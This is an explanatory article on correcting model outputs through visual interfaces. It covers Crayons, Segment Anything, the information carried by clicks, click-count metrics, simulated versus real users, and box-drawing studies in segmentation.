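# Correcting AI model outputs through visual interfaces

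## What it means to correct a model by eye

A visual correction interface shows a machine-learning model's input and output in one picture and lets a person fix the output by clicking, drawing or dragging on that picture. An early example is Crayons, which Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University presented in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). They built it for designers who knew nothing about image processing but wanted to use a camera as an input device, for instance to follow a hand or a laser spot.

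A designer using Crayons loads some photographs, names the classes of interest and gives each a colour, such as light pink for skin and dark blue for background. A few strokes of each colour are enough to start. Crayons then assigns a class to every pixel and shows the result as a semi-transparent layer over the photograph, and the designer paints again wherever the layer is wrong. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) gives the example of a hand. The first strokes produced a classifier that labelled too much of the picture as background. The designer painted skin onto the parts of the hand it had missed, and the next version covered most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin. Another round of painting corrected this.

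A model is a procedure that turns an input into an output. In Crayons, the input is a photograph, represented by about 175 numbers per pixel (its colour, and the colours of surrounding squares up to 27 pixels wide), and the output is a class for each pixel. The pixels that a model assigns to one object form a segmentation mask. Parameters are the adjustable values in a model that determine its output for a given input. Crayons uses a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "is the red value at least T?", so its parameters are the feature tested and the threshold T at each branch. Training sets the parameters from examples, which in Crayons are the painted pixels. Inference is the use of the trained model on an image. Crayons is a human-in-the-loop system because a person's painting is part of how the model learns. The term also covers systems in which a person's input helps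 to produce a single result.

At each branch of the tree, the algorithm tries different features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds, which was too little time to search every threshold, so they searched only the middle fifth of each feature's values. Splits there divide the examples into roughly equal halves, which keeps the tree about log2(N) questions deep for N examples, or about 18 questions for 200,000 painted pixels. They accepted that such a tree might learn less well because a designer who sees a mistake within seconds can paint over it.

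A ten-user comparison of two fitting algorithms showed the limits of that trade. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a critical review of the field, reports that each user trained a skin classifier until it agreed with a reference labelling on 97.5% of pixels. Two groups used the algorithms in different orders. They averaged 3:06 and 3:51 minutes with the algorithm that generalized better to unpainted pixels, and 10:35 and 10:26 minutes with the one that fitted faster, presumably because the faster one left users more mistakes to correct. The order of testing is unlikely to explain the gap, since it appears in both groups, but the comparison came without confidence intervals or significance tests, and ten users are too few to establish the gap's size.

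The 97.5% target is also less strict than it sounds. On an image of 320 by 240 pixels, it allows 1,920 wrong pixels. If a hand fills a tenth of the picture, a classifier that labels everything as background scores 90%. In a separate test by Fails and Olsen with a 98% target, five users took an average of 5 minutes 20 seconds to build a skin classifier and 39 seconds to build a laser-spot classifier. People finished sooner if they painted a little and looked at the result, rather than painting laboriously between updates, or if they let the tool work rather than trying to predict what it would do.

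### The five-step loop

Crayons and its successors repeat the same cycle:

1. The system displays a result.
2. The person notices an error.
3. The person marks it.
4. The system updates.
5. The system displays the new result.

Something can go wrong at each point.

The display may hide the errors that users need to correct. In Crayons, users set the opacity of the layer that shows the classifier's output, and Fails and Olsen show the same image of a hand at three settings. When the layer is faint, the user's paint is clear but the classification is hard to see. At a middle setting, the mislabelled edges of the hand stand out. When the layer is opaque, the hand disappears, but scattered small mistakes to its left become obvious. Drawing the input, output and correction in the same coordinates, or in a shared visual space, is therefore a start, but users may still miss errors.

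Looking for errors takes time even when nothing needs fixing. Sporring describes an annotation study by Benenson and colleagues in which people spent about four seconds on a mask they left unchanged. Later rounds of correction took longer, perhaps because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. People also miss errors or trust the model too readily.

A user's marks don't always show what the user meant. Some of the five Crayons users painted haphazardly, which didn't hurt their results in that test but could have. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) describes a deeper problem, which is that users may label examples by features that the system cannot represent. In Crayons, for example, the features captured colour at several scales but not shape, so if a designer had painted an open palm in one colour and a fist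 in another, the tree could not have learned the difference.

Unmarked pixels may not have been approved, since a person may never have looked at them, may have looked and missed the error, or may have seen it and not bothered to mark it. Sporring treats these as separate reasons an error may go unmarked. Some systems do treat a lack of response as feedback. ReGroup, a tool for building contact groups on a social network, treated a skipped contact as a sign that the contact did not belong. That may be reasonable for a short ordered list, but it is much riskier for an image with tens of thousands of pixels.

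The update can repair the marked spot and damage something else, as when extra skin paint made the hand classifier label background as skin. It can also make the model overfit, which means fitting the given examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Wu, Weld and Heer studied people who adjusted which features a text classifier used to judge sentiment. On average the adjustments did not improve the model, and they could make it generalize worse. The result does not transfer directly to painting pixels, which is a different task from choosing words, but in both tasks people can be drawn to fix the case in front of them.

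When the new result appears, the person has to decide whether to stop, and the picture may not help much. Participants in the five-user test had a special version of Crayons that compared each classifier with a hand-labelled reference and reported the percentage of matching pixels. Ordinary users have no such number, and they would have less need of the tool if they had a fully labelled reference for their images. A later Brigham Young thesis, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, addressed this gap, noting that Crayons gave no guidance about which pixels to label or when the task was complete. A clean result on photographs the designer has already painted is also weak evidence that the classifier will work on the next one. And where training runs in the background, the displayed result may come from an older version of the model, so the person may correct an error that no longer exists.

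### What a correction can change

The same stroke on the same picture can correct either a single result or the model itself. Correcting the result changes one output and leaves the model's parameters as they were. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model that Meta released in 2023, works this way in ordinary use, where each further click can improve the current mask without changing the parameters. Correcting the model changes it so that later outputs differ too. Crayons does this, and so does Cellpose 2.0, a tool for outlining cells, in which a person corrects the predicted masks, the system retrains on them, and the new model processes the next image.

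The practical way to tell which of these is happening is to check whether a correction changes what the model does with an image that nobody has corrected. The interface alone does not show this, and neither does a change in the parameters. BIFSeg, a medical segmentation method, adjusts a network's parameters in response to scribbles, but only to improve the result for the image on the screen. MultiverSeg leaves the parameters unchanged but keeps finished images and masks as context for later ones, so earlier corrections still affect later results.

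A tool that is better at one task may be worse at the other. Sporring cites a study in which five people annotated organoids (small lab-grown tissues) with two tools, taking about 0.7 seconds per object with each. During annotation, masks made with CellPose scored 0.76, against 0.72 for a fine-tuned microscopy version of Segment Anything. On separate test images, CellPose scored 0.42 and the Segment Anything version scored 0.51. The better choice could therefore depend on whether someone needed finished masks right away or a model for later images.

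Users can also correct something other than a model's output. Some models come with an explanation, often a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input estimated to have influenced the answer. If a classifier names a bird correctly but its map highlights the branch, the user can mark the branch as irrelevant. Other models represent concepts that people can name, such as wing colour, and an interface can let the user change a concept's value and see whether the answer changes. With a robot, an operator may redirect the next action, for example by drawing a new path on the camera image. Timing matters more here than when redrawing a mask, because the operator cannot always undo a movement.

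### Interactive learning, retraining and active learning

In ordinary machine learning, practitioners collect data, choose features and an algorithm, train a model, and show the results to subject experts. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes one such project, in which practitioners grouped protein structures and biochemists criticized the groups at meetings ("this cluster is too small"). After each meeting, the practitioners adjusted the settings and computed new groups. The team eventually grew frustrated and wrote algorithms that let people inspect many alternative groupings in a single sitting.

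That second way of working is called interactive machine learning. Amershi and colleagues define it by updates that are rapid (the model changes at once in response to input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (no single update changes it drastically). They present Crayons as a leading example, though it fits some parts of the definition better than others. Its updates were certainly rapid, but it generated a classifier from the painted examples at each round, and nothing in that procedure kept the change small or local, as the spill onto the background showed.

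Dudley and Kristensson argue that refining a model interactively draws input out of the user. They grant that training once on all the strokes from a Crayons session should produce the same classifier. Without the display, however, the designer would not have known to paint the edge of the hand. Olsen, in a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, observed that a user in a tight feedback loop changes the distribution of the training examples. Users concentrate their painting where earlier versions of the model failed, which is useful for training but makes the painted pixels a poor sample for estimating how often the model is right.

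Active learning gives the choice of examples to the algorithm. It scores the unlabelled examples and asks a person to label those that look most useful. A simple score is the entropy of the model's prediction. If p is the predicted probability that a pixel is skin, then

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 1/2. The weakness of this score is that it cannot separate a pixel the model has yet to learn about from one that is ambiguous in itself. A method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) compares several candidate models that all remain plausible given the labels so far:

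BALD score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

If every candidate gives a blurred pixel a probability of 1/2 of being skin, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both one bit. The score is therefore zero, and a label would not help to choose between the candidates. If half of the candidates give a probability of 1 and the other half give 0, the average prediction is still 1/2, but each candidate's entropy is zero. The score is then one bit, and it is worth asking for a label because it would rule out half of the candidates.

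Active learning can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, but it usually treats the person as an oracle who answers whatever it asks. Amershi and colleagues recount an experiment by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot by example. Learning converged faster when the robot requested the examples, but people found the constant questions annoying, and some reported that they "turn their brain off". Their mental models of how the robot learned also got worse.

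The survey *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* sorts such methods by who controls the learning. The system controls it in active learning, and human experts control it in what the survey calls machine teaching. Interactive machine learning involves a closer exchange between the two. Visual correction tends to mix these approaches. The software may pick the image or region to show, while the person decides which pixels to mark, and these may differ from the ones a BALD score would have picked. The thesis on guided learning tried such a mixture in Crayons, testing seven active-learning techniques in simulation and with users. The three designed specifically for Crayons performed about as well as the others with much less computation, which is important when the next picture must appear within seconds.

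## Input, output and correction in one picture

When a designer using Crayons paints over a fingertip, the stroke falls on the same pixels as the fingertip in the photograph and the wrong colour in the classifier's layer. An interface has a shared visual space if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's output appears in the coordinates of its input.
2. The user makes the correction in those coordinates.
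3. The display soon shows what the correction changed.

The coordinates can also be those of a data plot. In *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations*, Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2024) plot data points from two classes on a plane and shade the plane by the model's predictions. A user who sees the boundary between the classes in the wrong place can pause training, pick a point and draw an arrow towards where the other class should begin. Training then adds a penalty of |s + 1|, where s is about −1 if the model's probability for the point's own class falls along the arrow and about +1 if it rises. The penalty is therefore about 0 when the arrow agrees with the model and about 2 when it disagrees. The user watches the boundary move when training resumes.

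The same screen has curves of test accuracy. They show whether the model is improving, but a user can't mark a curve to show which part of the plane is wrong. Other common kinds of feedback also fall short of the definition:

| Interface | Output drawn over the input? | Correction made there? | Effect visible soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting in Crayons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dashboard of accuracy scores | No | No | No |
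| Thumbs-up button under a mask | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Text chat about a picture | Sometimes | No | Yes |

With a thumbs-down, the user can report that a mask is wrong but not where. In a chat, the user has to describe in words where they see the error.

Drawing the output over the input isn't enough either. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In passive observation, the user only looks. In interactive observation, the user can also change the input and see what happens. Only interfaces that let the user's feedback change the model or its decision count as interactive collaboration. A saliency map over a scan meets the first condition above, but it is still passive observation if the user can't act on it.

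### Norman's two gaps

In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), Hutchins, Hollan and Norman described two gaps between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants from the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation separates what the system displays from the person's understanding of it.

Donald Norman also divided an interaction into seven stages, which *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) sets out. A person establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies the actions, carries them out, perceives the new state of the system, interprets it, and compares it with the goal. A shared visual space mostly saves work in specifying the actions and interpreting the result. Painting in Crayons lets a designer fix a fingertip without working out which of the decision tree's many thresholds affected those pixels, as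 they would have to if they could only edit the tree. Similarly, a list of the classes of all 76,800 pixels in a 320 by 240 image would contain the same information as the coloured layer, but nobody could find the fingertip in it.

The picture helps less with forming the intention. If the edge of the hand is blurred, the designer still has to decide where it lies.

Showing input, output and correction in one picture can also give users the wrong idea of what a correction does. Hutchins and his co-authors attributed part of the feeling of directness to representations that behave as if they were the objects themselves. A mask in a drawing program behaves this way, since paint changes only the pixels under the brush. In Crayons, painting retrains the classifier, which can change its output anywhere in the image. A user who thinks of the brush as an eraser may not look for changes far from the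 stroke.

### Describing a picture in words

Someone who asks an image model for a kite above a lighthouse, and gets the kite on the wrong side, has to correct its position using words. Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues in *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces* (2025) that users of generative models cannot form a working idea of how a prompt becomes a picture. They can't predict what a change to the prompt will do, so they have to keep rewording it until something suitable comes out. He says such interfaces will remain terrible until users can predict how the input affects the output. He partly blames the ambiguity of natural language and the lack of shared meanings between people and models.

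Subramonyam and colleagues, including Agrawala, give a more mixed account of language models. Plain language narrows the gulf of execution because the user no longer has to learn commands, but the gulf of evaluation may widen because the output varies. They add a "gulf of envisioning", in which the user doesn't know what the model can do, how to instruct it, or what output to expect.

Studies of image generation fit this account. In *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2023), people designing with a text-to-image tool could express broad ideas very quickly but struggled to control position, layout and lettering. Image models have improved since, but *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) still found both of Norman's gaps. In several cases, participants who couldn't interpret what a model had done resorted to changing the prompt.

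One response is to let the user apply a prompt to a chosen part of the picture. *AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) describes a brush that applies the user's prompt wherever they paint. Painting over part of a picture of a castle, for example, changes the style and colour there. Another tool, a frame, generates a landscape around an existing drawing of a bird. Twelve people tried the tools and gave their reactions, which suggest why such tools might help, but the study did not measure how much time they save.

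The brush lets the user say where the picture should change, but the user still can't predict exactly what will appear there, so Agrawala's objection holds inside the painted area. This matters more if each attempt takes minutes or also changes parts of the picture that were right. Crayons users could work by trial and error because each attempt took seconds. Some requests, such as making a picture more serene, also suit words better than any brush because there is no particular pixel to click on.

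### How much information a click carries

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information by the entropy formula, and an average of only 0.47 bits if users approve nine results in ten.

A positive or negative click on a 1,000 by 1,000 image has 1,000,000 possible positions and two possible signs:

log2(2 × 1,000,000) ≈ 20.9 bits

About 19.9 of these bits come from the position and one from the sign. A system limited to yes/no questions ("is it in the left half?") would need up to 20 to identify one pixel.

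The figure of 20.9 bits is a ceiling, which a click reaches only if every pixel and both signs are equally likely. Real clicks are more predictable. Sporring describes a project called RClicks that used recorded clicks to build a model of where people tend to place them. Part of the variation that remains may also have nothing to do with the error. His analysis separates the two parts, which for a single click gives:

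entropy of the click = information about the error + leftover variation

Suppose a mask wrongly includes one of four doubtful patches, each 100 pixels and equally likely to be the wrong one. The user places a negative click in the wrong patch, with every pixel in it equally likely. There are 400 possible clicks, so the entropy of the click is log2(400), or about 8.6 bits. Two of those bits identify the wrong patch, and the other 6.6 record the click's arbitrary position within it.

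A user's marking habits can further reduce the information in a correction. Sporring's smallest example has two images of two pixels each. Each pixel is either object or background, so there are 16 possible answers. Marking the first pixel of the first image as background leaves eight answers, which supplies one bit. The system then shows one of the two images at random for a second mark. A user who always marks the first pixel supplies half a bit on average, because half of the time the second mark repeats the first one. A user who picks either pixel at random supplies three quarters of a bit on average.

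Where the user places a label can be informative even when the label itself isn't. In another of Sporring's examples, two possible answers agree on both visible pixels, but the user marks the first pixel if one answer is true and the second if the other is. The system can tell from the position which answer is true, but only if it has a model of the user's habit. A learner that only checks each label against the candidate answers would keep both.

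More bits don't guarantee a better model either. In the same four-pixel setting, one bit about a pixel that counts for half of the evaluation reduces the error four times as much as one bit about a pixel that counts for an eighth. So although a click can carry up to 21 times as much information as a thumbs-up vote, it won't necessarily improve the model 21 times as much.

### Do visual displays help people find errors?

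People have to find an error before they can click on it, and with thousands of images or documents, they first have to decide which one to open. Two studies tested displays designed to help with that choice. Both arrange whole items by the model's predictions or by their content, so they are more like maps of a collection than a shared visual space.

AnchorViz (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) is a visual display for text classifiers. Each document appears as a dot inside a ring, and the dot's colour shows the model's prediction. The user places "anchors" on the ring, each representing a topic, and documents similar to an anchor move towards it. In one scenario, a food blogger building a classifier for recipe pages makes an anchor from restaurant menus, which should not count as recipes. Some of the dots that move towards it are coloured as recipes. The blogger opens them and discovers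 catering pages, a category he hadn't thought of.

In Suh and colleagues' first study, 16 people spent about 20 minutes looking for the mistakes of a classifier for cooking pages. The researchers had deliberately weakened the classifier, which was right on all of its training pages but only 75.8% of test pages. They were especially interested in errors that remain even after the page is added to the training set. These errors occur because the model has no feature that captures what matters about the page. Uncertainty sampling picks the pages whose classifications are least certain. Of its picks, 47.8% were errors, but only 8.7% were errors that would remain after training on the page. Fifteen of the 16 people beat both uncertainty sampling and random sampling on the two measures.

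The errors they found were less valuable as training data than you would expect from these rates. Suh and colleagues restored the original features and retrained the classifier with each person's set of pages. All 16 sets improved accuracy more than the pages from uncertainty sampling, but only three did better than randomly chosen pages. The test set may have lacked some of the rare topics people found, which would hide part of the benefit.

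The second study had 14 people build classifiers from almost nothing, once with AnchorViz and once with uncertainty sampling and keyword search. For messages about cars, they labelled an average of 25 items with AnchorViz and 36 without it, and test accuracy was 0.79 both times. For messages about gun politics, they averaged 27 labels with AnchorViz and 48 without it, with accuracies of 0.69 and 0.68. Each average comes from seven people, and Suh and colleagues ran no significance tests comparing the interfaces. Sessions lasted 20 minutes with either interface, and people using AnchorViz spent part of that time arranging anchors, so fewer labels did not mean less time. Eight of the 14 preferred AnchorViz and two preferred the alternative. Some complained that AnchorViz was cluttered and that dots covered one another in the middle of the ring.

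*Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (Song, Ramos and Bodik, 2023) uses images from 40 minutes of video from a hospital construction site. One of its displays is a timeline of a model's scores, where a sudden dip suggests a frame worth checking. The other is a scatterplot that compares two models. If only one model detects a worker in a frame, at least one of the models is wrong.

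Song and colleagues randomly divided 20 people into two groups of ten. One group searched for errors with a query language, and the other also had the displays. The researchers then sorted the images people had captured into 11 error patterns, such as motion blur or poor light. For a model that judged the apparent size of workers, the group with the displays captured an average of 20.27 images per pattern, and the other group captured 6.36. For a model that located workers, the averages were 32.45 and 14.45. People with the displays also reported less mental demand and effort.

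Those ratios probably exaggerate the benefit. Neighbouring video frames look alike, and Song and colleagues suspect that the timeline helped people collect runs of similar images. The average number of people who found each pattern is harder to inflate this way, and it showed a smaller gap, with 5.63 of ten against 3.63 for the first model and 6.36 against 4.27 for the second. The study is good evidence that displays help people find errors, but it doesn't show that the models would have improved, because the researchers left out retraining to keep the sessions short.

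### Hard cases

The definition fits photographs easily because a mask has the same shape as the picture it came from. It fits other inputs and outputs less well, partly because it can be unclear what the user is trying to act on. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter, points out that Ben Shneiderman's original principles of direct manipulation refer twice to an "object of interest" without defining the term.

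**Text.** A summary and the document it summarizes are both text, but the fifth word of one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Gehrmann and colleagues addressed this with what they call collaborative semantic inference, which builds the missing connection into the model. They add a "hook", an intermediate choice that a person can read and change. In their summarizer, the hook z records which words of the source are important enough to include. The model predicts each next word y from the document x and the summary so far by adding up over the possible choices:

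p(y | x, summary so far) = Σ_z p(y | x, summary so far, z) × p(z | x, summary so far)

Suppose the model has a 0.7 probability of drawing on passage A next and a 0.3 probability of drawing on passage B, and that the word "flood" has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. The overall probability of "flood" is 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25. If the user changes the choice to B, the probability of "flood" rises to 0.6. The interface can also work from the summary back to the source. If the user types "flood" into the summary, the probability that it came from B is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72, and the interface can highlight that passage. The user can then see what a correction to either text corresponds to in the other. The drawback is that developers have to design the model and the interface together. Gehrmann and colleagues offer their summarizer as a proof of concept.

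Suppose a model calls a lump benign and a biopsy later shows cancer, although nothing in the scan distinguished the two. The model's output is one word about the whole patient, so a doctor who had to mark the error on the scan would have to invent a location for it. A form for entering the biopsy result would be a better interface, even though the result carries far fewer bits than a click on the scan.

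**A volume seen in slices.** A CT scan has three coordinates, and a mask can share all of them, so the first two conditions hold. The third is harder to meet because, if a scan has 200 slices and the screen shows one, a correction may change the other 199 out of sight. The arrangement can still be useful. Sporring reports that a physician used RootPainter3D to correct the outlines of 933 hearts while a model trained on the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. The 122-second average comes from one physician near the end of a long project and excludes pauses of 20 seconds or more.

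**An agent's log.** Suppose a software agent has taken 2,000 steps to carry out a request, reading files, editing them and running tests. The log numbers the steps, so a user can mark step 214 as a mistake. But the request was a sentence and the log is a list of actions, so positions in one don't match positions in the other. If the agent starts again from step 214, the later steps in the old log no longer match what it does, and the effect of the correction may take hours to appear. The mistake may also not be visible at the step where it happened, for example if the agent deleted a file that it needed a thousand steps later. A timeline like the one Song and colleagues built could direct the user to suspicious parts of the log. The edited file may be a better place than the log to make the correction, because a wrong line there has a position and the user can change it directly.

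## Correcting a single result with clicks, boxes and drawn marks

Correcting a wrong edge in a segmentation mask by hand means repainting it pixel by pixel. Promptable segmentation replaces most of that work with clicks. The user clicks a wrong pixel, and the model estimates which surrounding pixels are also wrong. The click doesn't change the model's parameters, so it corrects only the mask for the current image.

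### From a click to a mask

The Segment Anything models (SAM for short) work in four steps:

1. An image encoder converts the picture into features, which are lists of numbers describing each small patch and its surroundings.
2. A prompt encoder converts the user's clicks or box into numbers that the rest of the model can combine with the features. A click has a position and a sign, positive for "part of the object" and negative for "not part of it".
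3. A mask decoder combines the two and scores how likely each pixel is to belong to the object. The pixels above a threshold form the mask.
4. The user clicks on an error, and the decoder draws a new mask from all the clicks so far and the previous mask.

The encoder does most of the computation, and it runs only once per image. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) explains that the features in the current generation of models do not depend on the prompt, so each new click can reuse them. But clicks can't make up for bad features. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Croce and Hein in which a pattern pasted onto a picture could make SAM return an empty mask whatever the user's prompt.

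Other systems feed the clicks in at the start. *U-CFR* (Darko, Xian and colleagues, 2026) draws positive clicks as small disks on one map and negative clicks on another, adds the previous mask as a third map, and passes all three through the network with the picture. The whole network has to run again after every click, but the clicks can influence the features it computes. In both designs, the model adjusts the previous mask instead of rebuilding the whole outline from a few clicks.

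A click can also be ambiguous, since a click on a man's shirt could mean the shirt or the man. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having the decoder predict three candidate masks, score its confidence in each and keep the one with the highest score. If it keeps the shirt when the user wanted the man, a second positive click on his face should extend the mask to all of him.

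The original SAM (2023) took points, boxes or a rough mask and returned one object per prompt. SAM 2 (2024) extended this to video, using a memory of earlier frames to help follow the object. SAM 3 (2025) added prompts in the form of short noun phrases, such as "yellow school bus", and boxes around example objects, and it returns every matching object. The newest release, *SAM 3.1*, which Meta announced in March 2026, mainly makes video faster. It tracks up to 16 objects in one pass instead of using a separate pass for each, which raised the speed from 16 to 32 frames per second on videos with a medium number of objects.

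*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the step to phrases as a change from a spatial problem to a semantic one, where skill at placing clicks no longer transfers directly. That is true of the phrases, but SAM 3 still accepts positive and negative clicks on any single mask. Carion and colleagues compared three versions on a collection of 37 datasets, and the average IoU, in percent, was:

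| Model | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (2023) | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

Most of the improvement since 2023 is in the result of the first click, and all of that gain came with SAM 2. After five clicks, SAM 3 is only three points ahead of the original SAM, which still scores higher with five clicks than SAM 3 does with three.

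### Counting clicks

Suppose an object covers 40 pixels and the model's first mask covers 50, of which 35 are right. The mask and the object together cover 40 + 50 − 35 = 55 pixels, so

IoU = 35 / 55 ≈ 0.64

The user places a negative click on a patch of background, and the model removes 12 incorrect pixels. A positive click on a missing corner then adds four correct ones.

| | Pixels in the mask | Right pixels | Pixels in either | IoU |
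|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mask | 50 | 35 | 55 | 0.64 |
| After the negative click | 38 | 35 | 43 | 0.81 |
| After the positive click | 42 | 39 | 43 | 0.91 |

The second correction changed a third as many pixels as the first but raised the IoU by about half as much. Adding a missing pixel increases the intersection of the two masks without changing their union, which already includes that pixel. Removing a wrong pixel only shrinks the union. In the first mask, adding one missing pixel would have raised the IoU by 0.018, and removing one wrong pixel would have raised it by 0.012.

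The number-of-clicks score (NoC) is the number of clicks a system needs to reach a chosen IoU. If the first mask in the example also took one click, reaching 80% takes two clicks in total, and reaching 85% or 90% takes three. Researchers usually report the average over many images as NoC@85 or NoC@90.

The number of clicks needed depends heavily on the target IoU. On a standard set of photographs, the system of Darko and colleagues needed an average of 5.01 clicks to reach 90% and 10.79 to reach 95%, so the last five points took more clicks than the first 90. High targets are particularly hard to reach on small and thin objects. Adding one column of pixels to an otherwise perfect mask lowers the IoU to 0.67 for a wire two pixels wide, but only to 0.95 for a 20 by 20 square.

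The score also assumes that every click takes the same time, although Benenson and colleagues (2019) found that people spend much of their time looking. Suppose each round takes four seconds of looking, plus one second per click. Six clicks placed one at a time take 30 seconds, while six clicks in two rounds of three take 14, yet the NoC could be six in both cases. With three clicks per round, however, the second and third may mark errors that the first would have fixed.

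A system can also lower its NoC by clicking for itself. After each human click, the system of Darko and colleagues looks for the pixel where its own mask has an uncertain boundary. If p is the predicted probability that a pixel belongs to the object, the score for that pixel is

(1 − |2p − 1|) × (how sharply p changes there)

The first factor is largest at p = 0.5, and the second is large along an outline. The system then adds a positive click if p at the chosen pixel is above 0.51 and a negative one if p is below 0.49. These clicks always match the model's existing prediction at that pixel. They may sharpen a blurred edge, but they can't convey that the user wanted the whole man and not just his shirt.

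### Simulated users

The click counts in most papers come from simulated users. A typical simulated user compares the model's mask with the correct one, finds the largest wrong region and clicks near its centre. It never overlooks an error, confuses positive and negative clicks, or accidentally clicks on a blurred edge. Developers also tend to train their models on clicks from a similar program, so the test clicks look like the training clicks.

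RClicks, a 2024 project by Antonov and colleagues, tried to measure the difference between real and simulated clicks by collecting 475,544 real clicks and modelling where people click. Models needed about 5 to 29% more clicks to reach 90% IoU with simulated clicks that imitated the real ones than with the usual simulated clicks. At those rates, a reported average of five clicks would be between 5.25 and 6.45 in practice.

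Even the increase of 5 to 29% may be too low. Sporring notes that RClicks built its tasks for later clicks from selected errors in the models' masks, instead of recording people working freely from start to finish. Choosing where to click is easier than finding the error first, and the range doesn't cover errors that people never notice. He gives a related warning about SegAgent, a system that imitates "human-like" annotation. Its examples came from a program that compared masks with reference answers, so good imitation shows only that the system can copy the program.

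In *MEOW*, Winter, Wimmer and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view, calling such virtual users sufficient for training and evaluating models. They may well be sufficient for training, since nobody could ask people for millions of clicks. They can also show whether a change to a model helps when the clicks are good. But they are a weak basis for predicting how long a radiologist will need, because the simulation leaves out the time spent looking at the image.

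Tests with real users have been small. In one described by Sporring, two radiologists outlined ten adrenal tumours with MedSAM, a medical version of SAM. They did the tasks in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times. Another study compared BIFSeg, which adjusts its network to the image on the screen, with an older correction method. Both methods started from the same masks and used the same scribbles, which two clinicians had drawn on brain tumours. Results were measured by Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two masks divided by their combined size (35 right pixels in the example above give 70/90, or 0.78). BIFSeg scored 88.11% on whole tumours and 87.49% on tumour cores, compared with 85.18% and 85.93% for the older method. This is better evidence than a click count, but only for the narrow point that BIFSeg made better use of the same marks. Two clinicians are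 too few to show much about how results vary between people.

### Boxes and circles

A box often gives a better first mask than a click because it shows the object's size as well as its position. Most developers train and test their models on tight boxes (the smallest rectangle that contains the correct mask), sometimes with a little random variation, but people don't draw boxes this way.

Moskalenko and colleagues collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people, half on desktop computers and half on phones. Each of 500 pictures got 50 boxes. A participant saw the picture for three seconds, then saw only the target region for three seconds, and then drew one box on the full picture. The target was no longer marked by then, so participants couldn't trace its edges.

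To measure how far a box was from the tight one, the researchers used a loss that starts from 1 − IoU and adds penalties for a shifted centre or the wrong proportions. The distribution they fitted to the results has an average of about 0.22. A centred box with the right proportions has that loss when its sides are about 13% too long. Moving a box by even a single pixel sometimes made the mask much worse.

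The same model could therefore produce quite different masks when different people drew boxes around the same object. With the largest version of SAM 2.1, the average IoU on images from the DAVIS dataset was 85.7%, with a standard deviation between users of 12.0 points. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, the figures were 65.4% and 15.6 points. Boxes drawn on phones were further from the tight box than those drawn on desktops, which Moskalenko and colleagues attribute to small screens and fingers being imprecise.

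Part of this spread may come from the test itself. People had to remember the target briefly, although they could replay the sequence, and they couldn't adjust the box after seeing the mask. In ordinary use, a person who gets a bad mask can redraw the box or add a click. The study measures how often the first attempt goes wrong, which still matters because the person then has to make another correction.

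The researchers also built a search method, itself called BREPS, that looks for the boxes giving the best and worst masks while staying close to what people actually draw. Across ten datasets, the gap between the best and worst masks averaged 30% IoU. An ordinary user's result will usually fall somewhere in between.

Masks that are consistent across users can still be poor. The largest version of RobustSAM, a variant meant to withstand poor images, had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points between users on DAVIS, but its average IoU was 27.1%.

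In a study by Myers-Dean and others, cited by Moskalenko and colleagues, people who were free to choose how to mark an object circled it in more than 70% of cases and clicked on it in less than 15%. Software can turn a circle into a box by taking its outermost points, so an interface can let people draw circles and still use a model that takes boxes as input. The conversion loses some information. A circle drawn around a diagonal pencil follows it fairly closely, but the box also contains two large triangles of background. People can also define a tight box by clicking on an object's top, bottom, left and right edges, which takes about seven seconds per object.

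### Carrying a correction through a scan or video

Correcting one slice of a 200-slice CT scan is of limited use if the doctor has to repeat the correction on the other 199. *UniPro* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) carries the mask from one slice to its neighbours. To segment the next slice, the model compares each part of it with the starting slice and the four slices it processed most recently. Parts that resemble the object in those slices are likely to be included in the new mask.

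Suppose the doctor corrects slice 90 and the model works upwards. When it reaches slice 101, the references are slices 90, 97, 98, 99 and 100. Slice 90 stays in the set to limit drift, since a small error on slice 95 could pass to slice 96 and keep growing if the model used only the latest slices. During training, the researchers also ran the process backwards and penalized the model if it failed to reproduce the mask on the starting slice. Similarly, when a user changes the mask on one video frame with a click, SAM 3 carries the new mask through the other frames.

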